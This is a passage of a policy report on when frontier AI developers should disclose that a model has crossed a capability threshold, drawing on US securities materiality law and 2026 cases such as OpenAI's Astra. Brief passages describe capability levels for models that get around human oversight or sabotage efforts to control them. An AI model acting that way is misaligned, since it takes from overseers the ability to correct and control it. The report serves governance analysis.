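# When an AI developer must disclose that a capability threshold has been crossed: securities law as a model

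## What capability thresholds are and how securities disclosure works

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI model could contribute seriously to catastrophic harm unless new safeguards are in place. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, write these thresholds themselves. They also run most of the tests, decide when a model has crossed a threshold, and largely choose whom to tell and how soon. Securities law, which governs the sale of shares and other investments, has dealt with a similar problem since the 1930s: when a company must disclose something important that outsiders don't yet know. Whether the rules that lawmakers and courts developed would also work for dangerous AI capabilities depends on the details of both securities disclosure and capability thresholds.

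### Thresholds and the tests behind them

Developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it, during training and before and after release. A dangerous-capability evaluation gives the model a task that stands in for a harmful one, such as answering expert questions about handling pathogens or breaking into a practice network. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and the difference in their performance measures what the model adds. Because testers can't carry out the actual harm, every result is indirect evidence of what would happen outside the laboratory.

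A safety framework is a document in which a developer states its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a document, nine of which used capability thresholds. The developer promises that if a model reaches a threshold, it will limit what users can get the model to do and guard the model's weights more closely (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it). If the developer cannot do this well enough, most of the frameworks commit it to hold back the release, and eight of the twelve also set conditions for halting development. Companies first made these promises voluntarily, but California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Of the common elements METR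 found, "accountability", a loose heading for oversight inside and outside the company, is the closest to a duty of disclosure.

Most frameworks cover the same three dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks all three. A model reaches its "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. For example, someone with a biology degree but no experience of dangerous pathogens might get stuck halfway using published papers and a search engine. A model that diagnosed each failed step and got that person to the end would be giving this kind of help. It is unclear how many novices a model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness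 Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, pointed out that the definition could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them.

A model crosses OpenAI's higher threshold for cyberattacks, "Critical", if it can, without human help, find and exploit flaws in many well-defended real systems that the software's makers do not yet know about. It also crosses the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, such as shutting down a certain power company's control system.

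In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and continued testing. OpenAI said only that it could no longer rule out a crossing, so a rule triggered by a confirmed crossing would not have required the company to tell anyone at that point.

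OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards at the Critical level while a model is still under development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A model can therefore cross the threshold when only the developer's staff have used it. A disclosure duty that starts at product launch could easily fail to cover this internal use.

The example for AI research comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which the company has revised many times. The February 2026 version set the threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of AI progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happen in one. Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities. The two can differ greatly. Engineers who write code twice as fast will not double the pace of progress if they spend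 most of their time waiting for computing power to run experiments. The danger is less direct than that of a weapon, because it comes from faster research, which could lead AI to reach the other thresholds sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold.

Nine months earlier, Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. A disclosure rule has to distinguish findings from determinations. A finding is evidence, from tests or other data, that a model has or may soon have a dangerous capability. A determination is the developer's formal decision that the model has crossed the threshold. With Astra, test results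 and a formal conclusion arrived within days of each other. The gap can be longer, and a developer that would rather not reach a determination can usually find a reason to run more tests.

### Who needs to know

Saying that a developer "must disclose" a finding does not specify who must receive it, and what the duty requires depends a good deal on the recipient.

A developer can report to a public authority in confidence. The report can therefore include details that would be dangerous to publish, such as which tests the model passed and where the safeguards failed. The developer can also report early, while it is still unsure whether the model has crossed the threshold. The duty would require the developer to give the authority enough evidence to act on, for example by warning the operators of vulnerable systems or sending in its own testers.

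Public disclosure has to be less detailed. OpenAI's announcement about Astra named the threshold and the precautions but gave no test scores or examples of exploits. That is enough for outsiders to ask questions and hold the company to its framework, but hardly enough for them to check its conclusion.

Investors want to know how crossing a capability threshold affects the value of their shares. A crossing may lower that value by delaying a product or bringing in regulators, but it may also raise it. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) credited part of Anthropic's growth to Mythos, a cybersecurity model that had discovered more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws. The ability to find such flaws can attract customers and also alarm safety officials, and a filing written for investors could describe it accurately while leaving out most of what a safety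 official would ask.

Outside evaluators need access more than they need an announcement, because to check a finding they have to run the model and read the internal results. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent access of the kind employees have. But evaluators under a confidentiality agreement may learn everything and still be unable to tell anyone, so giving them access does not replace reporting to an authority.

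If one company's training methods have produced a dangerous ability, other developers may be weeks from the same result and should test for it. But knowing that the ability is achievable helps a competitor, and so does almost any explanation of how it arose. A duty to warn other developers would therefore probably have to cover the danger and useful precautions, but not the method.

### Securities disclosure in outline

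This report looks to securities law because the law has worked out investors' claim to information in more detail than any other group's. The analogy is based on similarities between public companies and frontier AI developers. Both hold private information that others need for their own decisions. That information is often uncertain, since merger talks may collapse and a worrying test result may turn out to be an artefact of the test. Both also have reasons to withhold it. Bad news lowers a company's share price, and a developer that discloses that it has crossed a threshold takes on the cost of new safeguards, perhaps delays a release, and shows its rivals what is technically possible.

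Securities law is an imperfect model for AI disclosure. Investors can avoid shares in a company they distrust, but the public can't opt out of a pandemic that an AI model helped cause. Disclosing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone build a weapon, a risk that news of a merger doesn't carry. The rules requiring prompt and honest disclosure therefore seem easier to apply to AI than the rules meant to give everyone the same information at once.

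In securities law, an issuer is a company or other body that sells securities such as shares. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees what issuers tell investors. Its staff check whether an issuer has told investors what the rules require, and leave investors to judge whether a share is a good buy.

Before a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it files a registration statement, normally on Form S-1, that describes its business, accounts and main risks. It may first submit a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When Anthropic announced in 2026 that it had submitted one, it said this gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review", and that it had not yet set a price or a number of shares. For some months, the SEC could read the draft but investors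 could not. Ordinary securities practice therefore already includes staged disclosure, first to an authority and later to the public.

The public version of an S-1 must describe the company's material risks, meaning roughly those a reasonable investor would consider important. When The Next Web listed the risks it expected in Anthropic's S-1, it put first the company's legal fight with the US government, after the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. It also listed the valuation and thin profit margins, but not dangerous capabilities.

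A company whose shares are trading files a full annual report on Form 10-K and shorter interim reports on Form 10-Q, which have long been quarterly. These reports follow the calendar, so news that breaks just after one can wait for the next. To fill part of this gap, the company must also file Form 8-K within days of any event on a fixed list, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of its chief executive. A listed company also may not give important news to favoured investors or analysts before everyone else.

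Besides requiring companies to file forms, securities law has a general ban on fraud, best known through the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The rule prohibits anyone, in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, from making an untrue statement of a material fact or omitting a material fact needed to keep their statements from being misleading. It therefore covers half-truths, which mislead because of what they omit, but not pure silence. American companies have no general duty to reveal all important news as soon as they have it.

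### Which developers fall under these rules

Until mid-2026, comparing AI safety with securities disclosure would have been mostly theoretical for the specialist AI companies, because they were private. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had been listed for years, as had Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. But these businesses are so large that one model's test results may matter little to investors.

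SpaceX, which includes xAI, the developer of the Grok models, was the first to change that when it began trading on June 12, after an offering that raised about $75 billion, according to Ruwitch's *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market* (2026). By October 20 it had issued its second quarterly earnings report as a public company, according to ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026). Its AI revenue for the quarter was $7.6 billion, more than its satellite internet service Starlink brought in, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

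Anthropic followed on November 19, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. It had raised $81.3 billion in the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic is the clearest test of the analogy because its business is AI models and it has published a threshold for almost every danger discussed above.

OpenAI is still private. Expecting the news to leak, it announced on June 8 that it had submitted a confidential S-1, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. He told *Fortune* that, with so much happening in AI safety, this would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public, and that the company had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders'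 interest, as Ma reported. Its president, Greg Brockman, said on November 4 that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

For now, OpenAI does not have to file annual reports or Forms 8-K. The fraud ban in Rule 10b-5 does apply to it, because the rule also covers private share sales, but the ban governs only what the company says to people who trade its shares and gives nobody else a right to information. OpenAI voluntarily published its conclusion about Astra within a day. A private developer that said nothing would not have broken the SEC's reporting rules, so a reporting duty meant to cover every frontier developer cannot depend on whether its shares are listed.

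## How a developer decides that a threshold has been crossed

If lawmakers want every frontier developer to report a crossed threshold, they have to choose which event triggers the duty to report. The crossing itself is a poor trigger because nobody observes it. Developers infer it from test results and then decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on.

### From the first test to a signed decision

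A model changes throughout its development, so developers test it repeatedly. It first learns from an enormous body of text (pretraining), then learns to follow instructions and use tools (post-training). Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff briefly check various versions of a model after post-training, considering factors such as size and general benchmark scores. If a version seems much more capable than the last one they assessed fully, they may give it a full assessment. Every new frontier model also gets a full assessment before its first release outside Google, although a small release to trusted testers can go ahead without one.

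Anthropic used to assess its models on a schedule. From October 2024, its policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of post-training improvements. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work, after finishing one round of tests three days late so that staff could get better performance from the model.

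Some biology tests take much more work than others. According to METR, when Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it measured the model's accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions. It also tested whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and ran uplift trials with novices. A computer can mark the LAB-Bench answers quickly, but a model may answer well and still be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask. An uplift trial comes closer to what the threshold describes, but it takes longer because the developer has to recruit people and watch them work.

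A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. Developers call this effort elicitation. Testers may let the model reason step by step before it answers, give it tools such as a web browser, or take the best of many attempts. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will usually fail on a single try, but it has an 88% chance of solving the problem at least once in twenty independent tries. That is good enough for an attacker who can tell which attempt worked. Testers may also use a version of the model without its safeguards, because a refusal would hide the ability. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or repeated attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models.

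Google DeepMind assumes that outsiders may put much more effort than its own testers into drawing out a model's abilities, so it designs its evaluations to err on the side of caution. But it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than Google does at speeding up AI research, so it may also judge a model's ability to speed up that research from Google's own rate of progress.

Staff then have to compare the results with the wording of the threshold, and no single score determines whether the model has crossed it. Until October 2024, Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It stopped because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff now write an argument from whatever evidence they have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet give much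 detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This flexibility probably makes the decisions more accurate, but it also means that an authority can't search the records for the day a score passed an agreed number.

At Anthropic, specialists draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. They need both bodies' approval only if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a team of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the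 final decision. Google DeepMind leaves the decision on whether to release a model to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and Anthropic was the only company that described a dedicated risk officer in detail. If a legal duty to disclose starts when "the company" concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, the law has to specify whose conclusion counts. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people with the final say also run the business and have to consider revenue and release dates.

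### Why the date is hard to fix

If a model fails a test of a dangerous ability after serious elicitation, it probably lacks that ability. Passing is weaker evidence that it has the ability, because the test only approximates the real task, which is usually harder. So there is often a period, sometimes lasting through several models, when a developer can't show that a model has crossed a threshold but can't rule it out either. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if it could show that the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model in the uncertain range needed stronger safeguards, even if Anthropic had not determined that it had crossed a threshold.

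One of Google DeepMind's capability levels concerns a model's ability to notice details of its own situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A developer with a threshold like this can't delay a determination by citing uncertainty, because the uncertainty means the threshold has been crossed.

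Other thresholds leave much more to interpretation. A model reaches Google's critical level for biological, chemical and similar weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources in a way that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply this definition, staff must estimate how many people would try to use such a weapon, how many more would succeed with the model's help, and how much damage they would do. Tests of the model provide only part of this information, so two careful teams could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many of the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

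A threshold can also be defined by the wrong capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks requires a model to automate the work, although models might greatly strengthen human hackers well before that. The danger would then rise sharply, but the developer would have no crossing to report. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that capability levels set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

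Developers can also change how a threshold is worded. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of those revisions altered a threshold. It gave sensible reasons, such as describing the danger of new biological weapons more accurately. Still, the same test result could fall below the threshold in March and above it in August, or the other way round.

A finished model can gain abilities because engineers keep building better software around it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so a judgement about the model depends partly on which tools exist. Google DeepMind therefore tries to test its models with the additions that people are likely to build, but it can't foresee them all. A model that was below a threshold on release may rise above it months later, when nobody is testing it.

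With AI research, the evidence may be a trend that a developer can see only in hindsight. A model reaches Google's first level for research if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Suppose a company finished a new model every three months and its rate of progress doubled in January. It might need three models, or about nine months, to distinguish the change from luck. Anthropic's research threshold also covers acceleration that the company only expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's determination of November 2026 rested on such an expectation. A developer can form an expectation before it can measure a trend, but the day it formed the expectation may be hard to identify.

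### The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks compared

OpenAI rates each model separately for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. On November 17, 2026, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High for self-improvement, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it rated below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for both models, has separate sets of biology tests for the High and Critical levels.

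Anthropic defines its weapons thresholds by what an AI system can do. Its research threshold can instead depend on the overall pace of AI progress, so the company may cross it without being able to attribute the crossing to one model. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. A rule requiring developers to report crossing their own thresholds would therefore have covered OpenAI's Astra, but might have missed an identical model at Anthropic. Google DeepMind has critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and an exploratory one for large-scale manipulation.

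Google DeepMind is the only one of the three with a formal early-warning system. Each of its critical levels has an "alert threshold" set slightly below it, to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff estimate how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If they conclude that the model is still far away and the risks are acceptable, they may adjust the alert threshold. This makes sense if the original threshold was too cautious, but the framework gives no figures for the alert thresholds, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an adjustment was justified. In April 2026 Google also added "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

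OpenAI's High level serves as a warning that a model is approaching Critical, but its framework has no formal level below High. OpenAI has given informal warnings instead. For example, METR noted that before OpenAI added safeguards to its research tool, deep research, it described the model as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic has no lower level either, though it concedes in its policy that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for AI research.

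If a model reaches a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind says "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where doing so will help make frontier AI safe. The information may include test results and plans for safeguards. "Aim" is weaker than "will", and the promise has no deadline. The word "unmitigated" probably matters most, because Google has not promised to tell governments anything if it believes its safeguards have dealt with the danger. Whether the safeguards work is one of the main things a government would want to check.

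Anthropic's promises mostly concern publication. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish a risk analysis "within 30 days of determining" that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. This last promise is close to a proper disclosure rule, since it has an audience, a starting event and a number of days. However, the 30 days begin with the determination, so Anthropic could take months to decide and still meet the deadline.

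The 30-day promise also covers only two kinds of risk: models that might sabotage human efforts to control them, and automated AI research. If staff were using an unreleased model that could help design a biological weapon, the promise wouldn't require Anthropic to publish anything about that ability. The policy doesn't include a general promise to notify a government when a threshold is crossed, and Anthropic deals with any further legal requirements in separate documents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the risk reports for making the company more transparent but pointed out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

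OpenAI's main commitment to publish its test results covers major releases. Its August 2026 announcement about Astra went further because the model was still unreleased. OpenAI also said it would work with government agencies to test the model. In May, the company had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it said sets out how its practices fit the new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

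### Four decisions and their dates

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), including tighter security for the model's weights and filters that block dangerous questions about biology. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models had crossed the biological threshold, but it could no longer do so for this one, though it had not determined that the model had crossed it. Eight days before the release, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may well be right, but the change shows that a developer can alter what a crossing requires just before it has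 to comply.

OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had warned in June that its models were approaching the High level in biology. When it released the agent in July, it treated the agent as High without definite evidence that the agent could give novices the kind of help the threshold describes.

OpenAI began planning in December 2025 as though its new models could reach a High cybersecurity rating, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). Sam Altman announced the first model with that rating eight weeks later, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026). The model, GPT-5.3-Codex, writes software.

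| Model and danger | Public warning | Decision announced | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology | February 2025 | May 22, 2025 (precaution) | May 22, 2025 |
| ChatGPT Agent, biology | June 2025 | July 17, 2025 (precaution) | July 17, 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity (High) | December 10, 2025 | February 5, 2026 | February 5, 2026 |
| Astra, cybersecurity (Critical) | August 7, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | September 3, 2026 |

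Anthropic gave the warning about Claude Opus 4 when it released the model's predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saying there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. In the first three cases, the public learned of the decision on the day the model came out. The worrying test results must have come earlier, but these dates don't show how much earlier.

Astra's dates are clearer. On August 6, OpenAI reached a preliminary conclusion that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. On August 10, the company was still testing the model and had not classified it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, 26 days after its preliminary conclusion, it announced that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model to the public two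 days later as GPT-6 Astra.

The finding, the determination and the release therefore happen on different dates, and lawmakers can start a reporting duty from any of them. If OpenAI had only had to report Astra on release, an authority could have learned of the danger at the same time as the model's first users. A duty that began with the determination, like the SEC's deadline for reporting cyberattacks on listed companies, would have given the authority about two days' notice. It would have given no notice of Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic added the safeguards without ever deciding that the model had crossed the threshold. A duty that began with the finding would have covered both models, and for Astra it would have started four weeks before release. But testers often get worrying results, and lawmakers would have to define which are important enough to report.

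## Deciding whether a finding is important enough: the materiality test

If developers had to report every worrying test result, an authority would receive far more than it could read, but if they had to report only conclusive results, it would often find out too late. Listed companies face the same difficulty with drilling results, merger talks and complaints about their products. American courts deal with it by asking whether a fact is material, meaning that there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They worked out what this means in a handful of cases, the first of which concerned a copper mine.

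### The first drill core

In November 1963, an American mining company called Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a 655-foot hole near Timmins, Ontario, where its surveys had picked up unusually conductive rock. The chief geologist examined the core and estimated that most of its length contained about 1.15% copper and 8.64% zinc. A laboratory got similar figures in December and also found silver. The company's geophysicist and four of its expert witnesses had never seen or heard of a comparable first hole.

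Texas Gulf didn't yet own all the surrounding land. Its president told the exploration team to keep the results secret, even from other directors, and the team hid the hole and deliberately drilled a barren one nearby. The company then stopped drilling until March 31, 1964, while it bought land. During those months, people who knew about the core, and others they had apparently tipped off, bought shares and calls (options that pay off if the share price rises). Their combined holdings rose from 1,135 shares and no calls to 8,235 shares and 12,300 calls.

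By April 10, several more holes had struck copper and rumours of a rich find were spreading. On April 12, the company issued a press release calling the reports exaggerated and saying the drilling had led only to "preliminary indications that more drilling would be required". Four days later it announced that it had found at least 25 million tons of ore. The shares closed at about $17 on the day drilling began and about $36 on the day of the announcement. A month later they were selling for $58.

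The SEC sued the company and the insiders. The trial judge decided that the drilling results didn't become material until April 9, because the defence's experts all agreed that one core doesn't establish a mine. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, overturned that part of the ruling in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968). It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude for the company. In November 1963 nobody could be sure of a mine, but the chance was more than marginal and the mine would be enormous.

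Rough arithmetic shows why the first core mattered. Suppose the mine was worth $40 a share, which is about how much the share price had risen by May. A one-in-five chance of the mine would then have been worth $8 a share, when the shares cost about $18. Few investors would ignore that, even though there was probably no mine.

The trial judge had said that the materiality test should be conservative. The Second Circuit replied that speculators are reasonable investors too. It also considered the insiders' own purchases the only truly objective evidence of how important the core was. Some of the insiders had never before bought calls or even the company's shares.

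A developer with a worrying test result could argue, as the defence's experts did, that one test doesn't establish that a model has crossed a threshold. The court answered that a finding can be important months before anyone can make a determination. An authority could also consider a developer's behaviour, as the court did with the company before it. OpenAI's pause of internal activities with Astra in August 2026 was better evidence of how seriously it took its early tests than anything its staff might have said afterwards. But a developer might put off a sensible precaution to avoid creating evidence against itself, so a rule should probably treat precautions as a reason to report, not as a sign of wrongdoing.

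The insiders' offence was to trade while the public didn't know about the core. The court did not say that Texas Gulf should have announced it in November, since buying the land quietly was a legitimate aim and silence alone is usually lawful. The press release raised a separate question, which the appeals court sent back to the trial judge. In *Securities and Exchange Com'n v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1970), the judge considered testimony from twenty shareholders who had sold because of the release and twelve who had kept their shares or bought more. He found that the release had misled reasonable investors and that its drafters had not taken enough care. He held that a company that chooses to answer rumours has to give the basic facts it knows. By this standard, a developer that publicly described a test result as "preliminary" would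 also have to say what the result was.

### What a reasonable investor would want to know

The standard definition of materiality comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.*, a 1976 U.S. Supreme Court case about a takeover. Shareholders had to vote on a proposal for National Industries to acquire TSC Industries, and one of them complained that the documents they received omitted facts, including a letter from an investment bank with unfavourable information about the deal. An appeals court sided with the shareholder and defined material facts as all those a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder "would" consider the fact important. The justices worried that under the looser definition, managers who feared being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

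In the justices' other wording of the test, an omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. The same fact can therefore be material one month and trivial the next. The first report that a model can plan a break-in to a computer network may change what people believe about the model, while a fifth such report from a similar test may add almost nothing.

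The TSC definition is fairly easy to apply to something that has already happened, such as a fire at a factory. It is harder to apply to merger talks because they often collapse. In September 1976, Combustion Engineering began discussing a merger with Basic, a company that made heat-resistant materials for steelmakers. Over the next two years Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating, and in December 1978 it accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

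Basic's lawyers argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides have agreed on the price and structure of the deal. In *Basic v Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this rule and the three reasons given for it. The first was that news of tentative talks would mislead investors. The Court, quoting another judge, answered that investors are not "nitwits" and know that deals can fall through. The second was that negotiators need secrecy. The Court replied that secrecy may affect when a company has to disclose the talks, but not whether investors would consider them important. The third was that managers need a clear line. The Court agreed that a clear line is easier to follow, but said this did not justify leaving out important facts.

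The Court replaced the rule with the Texas Gulf approach. To judge how likely a merger is, a court looks for signs of serious interest, such as board resolutions and actual negotiations. It then considers how much the merger would matter to the company. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, a summary of the case, describes this as multiplying probability by magnitude, although judges seldom put a number on either.

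Basic's proposed rule resembles a disclosure duty that starts when a developer determines that a threshold has been crossed, since in both cases the people with something to hide control when the duty starts. The Court's point about secrecy also applies well to AI. A biology result that is too dangerous to publish can still be important enough to report in confidence.

### Why a fixed cut-off doesn't work

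Matrixx Initiatives, the next company to ask for a clear line, wanted a statistical one. It sold a cold remedy called Zicam, which investors said accounted for about 70% of its sales. In 1999 a doctor called its customer service line about a cluster of patients who had lost their sense of smell, possibly because of Zicam's nasal gel. By September 2003 a researcher at the University of Colorado had seen ten such patients. When he and a colleague prepared to present their findings, Matrixx told him he could not use its name or its products' names. In October the company told investors that Zicam was "poised for growth". In November it warned them in a filing that product liability claims could hurt the business, but did not mention that two customers had already sued.

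Investors later brought a fraud case, and Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Three federal appeals courts had accepted Matrixx's argument from drug companies, according to the National Law Review, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Doctors and regulators act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so investors have reason to care about such evidence too.

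Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* (2011) agreed with the result and gave a further reason for it. Whether a number of complaints is statistically significant depends on the comparison group, which could be everyone, everyone with a cold, or everyone who uses a nasal spray. A significance rule would therefore reward whoever hired the most inventive statistician. The problem would be worse for AI because the developer also chooses the size of the trial. A developer that recruited few enough people would get hardly any significant results and would almost never have to report.

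In 2009, ten years after the doctor's call, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered Matrixx to take corrective action. By then the FDA had more than 130 reports of lost smell. Still, the Court did not want companies to disclose every complaint. The FDA's system received nearly 500,000 reports of harm from drugs in 2009 alone, and the National Law Review quotes the Court as saying that "something more is needed" than the mere existence of a report. In this case investors could point to several doctors, earlier research on the dangers of zinc in the nose, and the lawsuits. Similarly, a biology result could carry more weight if experienced testers obtained it on a task close to the real one, after the developer's previous model had nearly passed.

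Many companies and auditors once assumed that an error in the accounts was immaterial if it was less than 5% of profit. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, issued in 1999, the SEC's staff accepted this test as a first step but said that companies and auditors should not rely on it alone. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $100 million and it reports $101 million, of which $2 million is a mistake. The mistake is only about 2% of profit, but without it the company would have missed the forecast. The staff also warned about small errors that turn a loss into a profit, hide a change in a trend, raise managers' pay or conceal an unlawful transaction.

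Test scores can mislead in the same way. A model that goes from 61% to 64% on a set of biology questions has hardly changed on average, but if the additional questions it gets right are about the step at which novices usually get stuck, it may now be able to help them complete the whole process. The SEC staff's list also includes errors that affect whether a company is complying with regulations. A developer should likewise take a small rise in a score seriously if it means the safeguards promised in its safety framework are no longer enough.

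### An ambiguous biology result, with numbers

Suppose a developer runs an uplift trial on an unreleased model. The developer recruits forty people with a basic scientific education and gives them a harmless laboratory task that stands in for part of making a biological weapon. Twenty use the model and twenty use only a search engine. Seven people in the model group finish the task, compared with three in the search engine group. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about a quarter of the time, so the result is far from statistically significant.

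Under Texas Gulf and Basic, the developer can't stop there. It has to estimate how likely it is that the model really helps, and what would follow if it does. Say that staff consider the trial together with their other tests and put the probability at 20%. Say also that if the model does help, releasing it with ordinary safeguards carries a 1% chance of an attack that causes $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is then:

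20% × 1% × $100 billion = $200 million

Even if the staff put the chance that the model helps at only 5%, the expected damage would still be $50 million. Writing a confidential report might take a few employees a week. On these numbers the result is well worth reporting, even though the staff think it is probably a false alarm.

When the possible damage is this large, almost any result passes the materiality test. Even at a probability of 0.1%, the expected damage is $1 million, so a developer could end up reporting every odd test score. Considering the total mix of information helps, because the focus is then on how much a result changes what the authority already believes. If the authority had put the chance at 15% before the trial and would put it at 20% afterwards, the trial would raise the expected damage by $50 million. A repeat trial that left the estimate at 20% would add nothing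 and could wait for a routine report.

All of these inputs are guesses, and the estimated chance of an attack could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The developer makes the guesses itself and has an incentive to guess low. The calculation is most useful when staff record it as they make it, because an authority can then ask why they chose 2% when an outside expert would have said 20%.

### When harm to the public is small to investors

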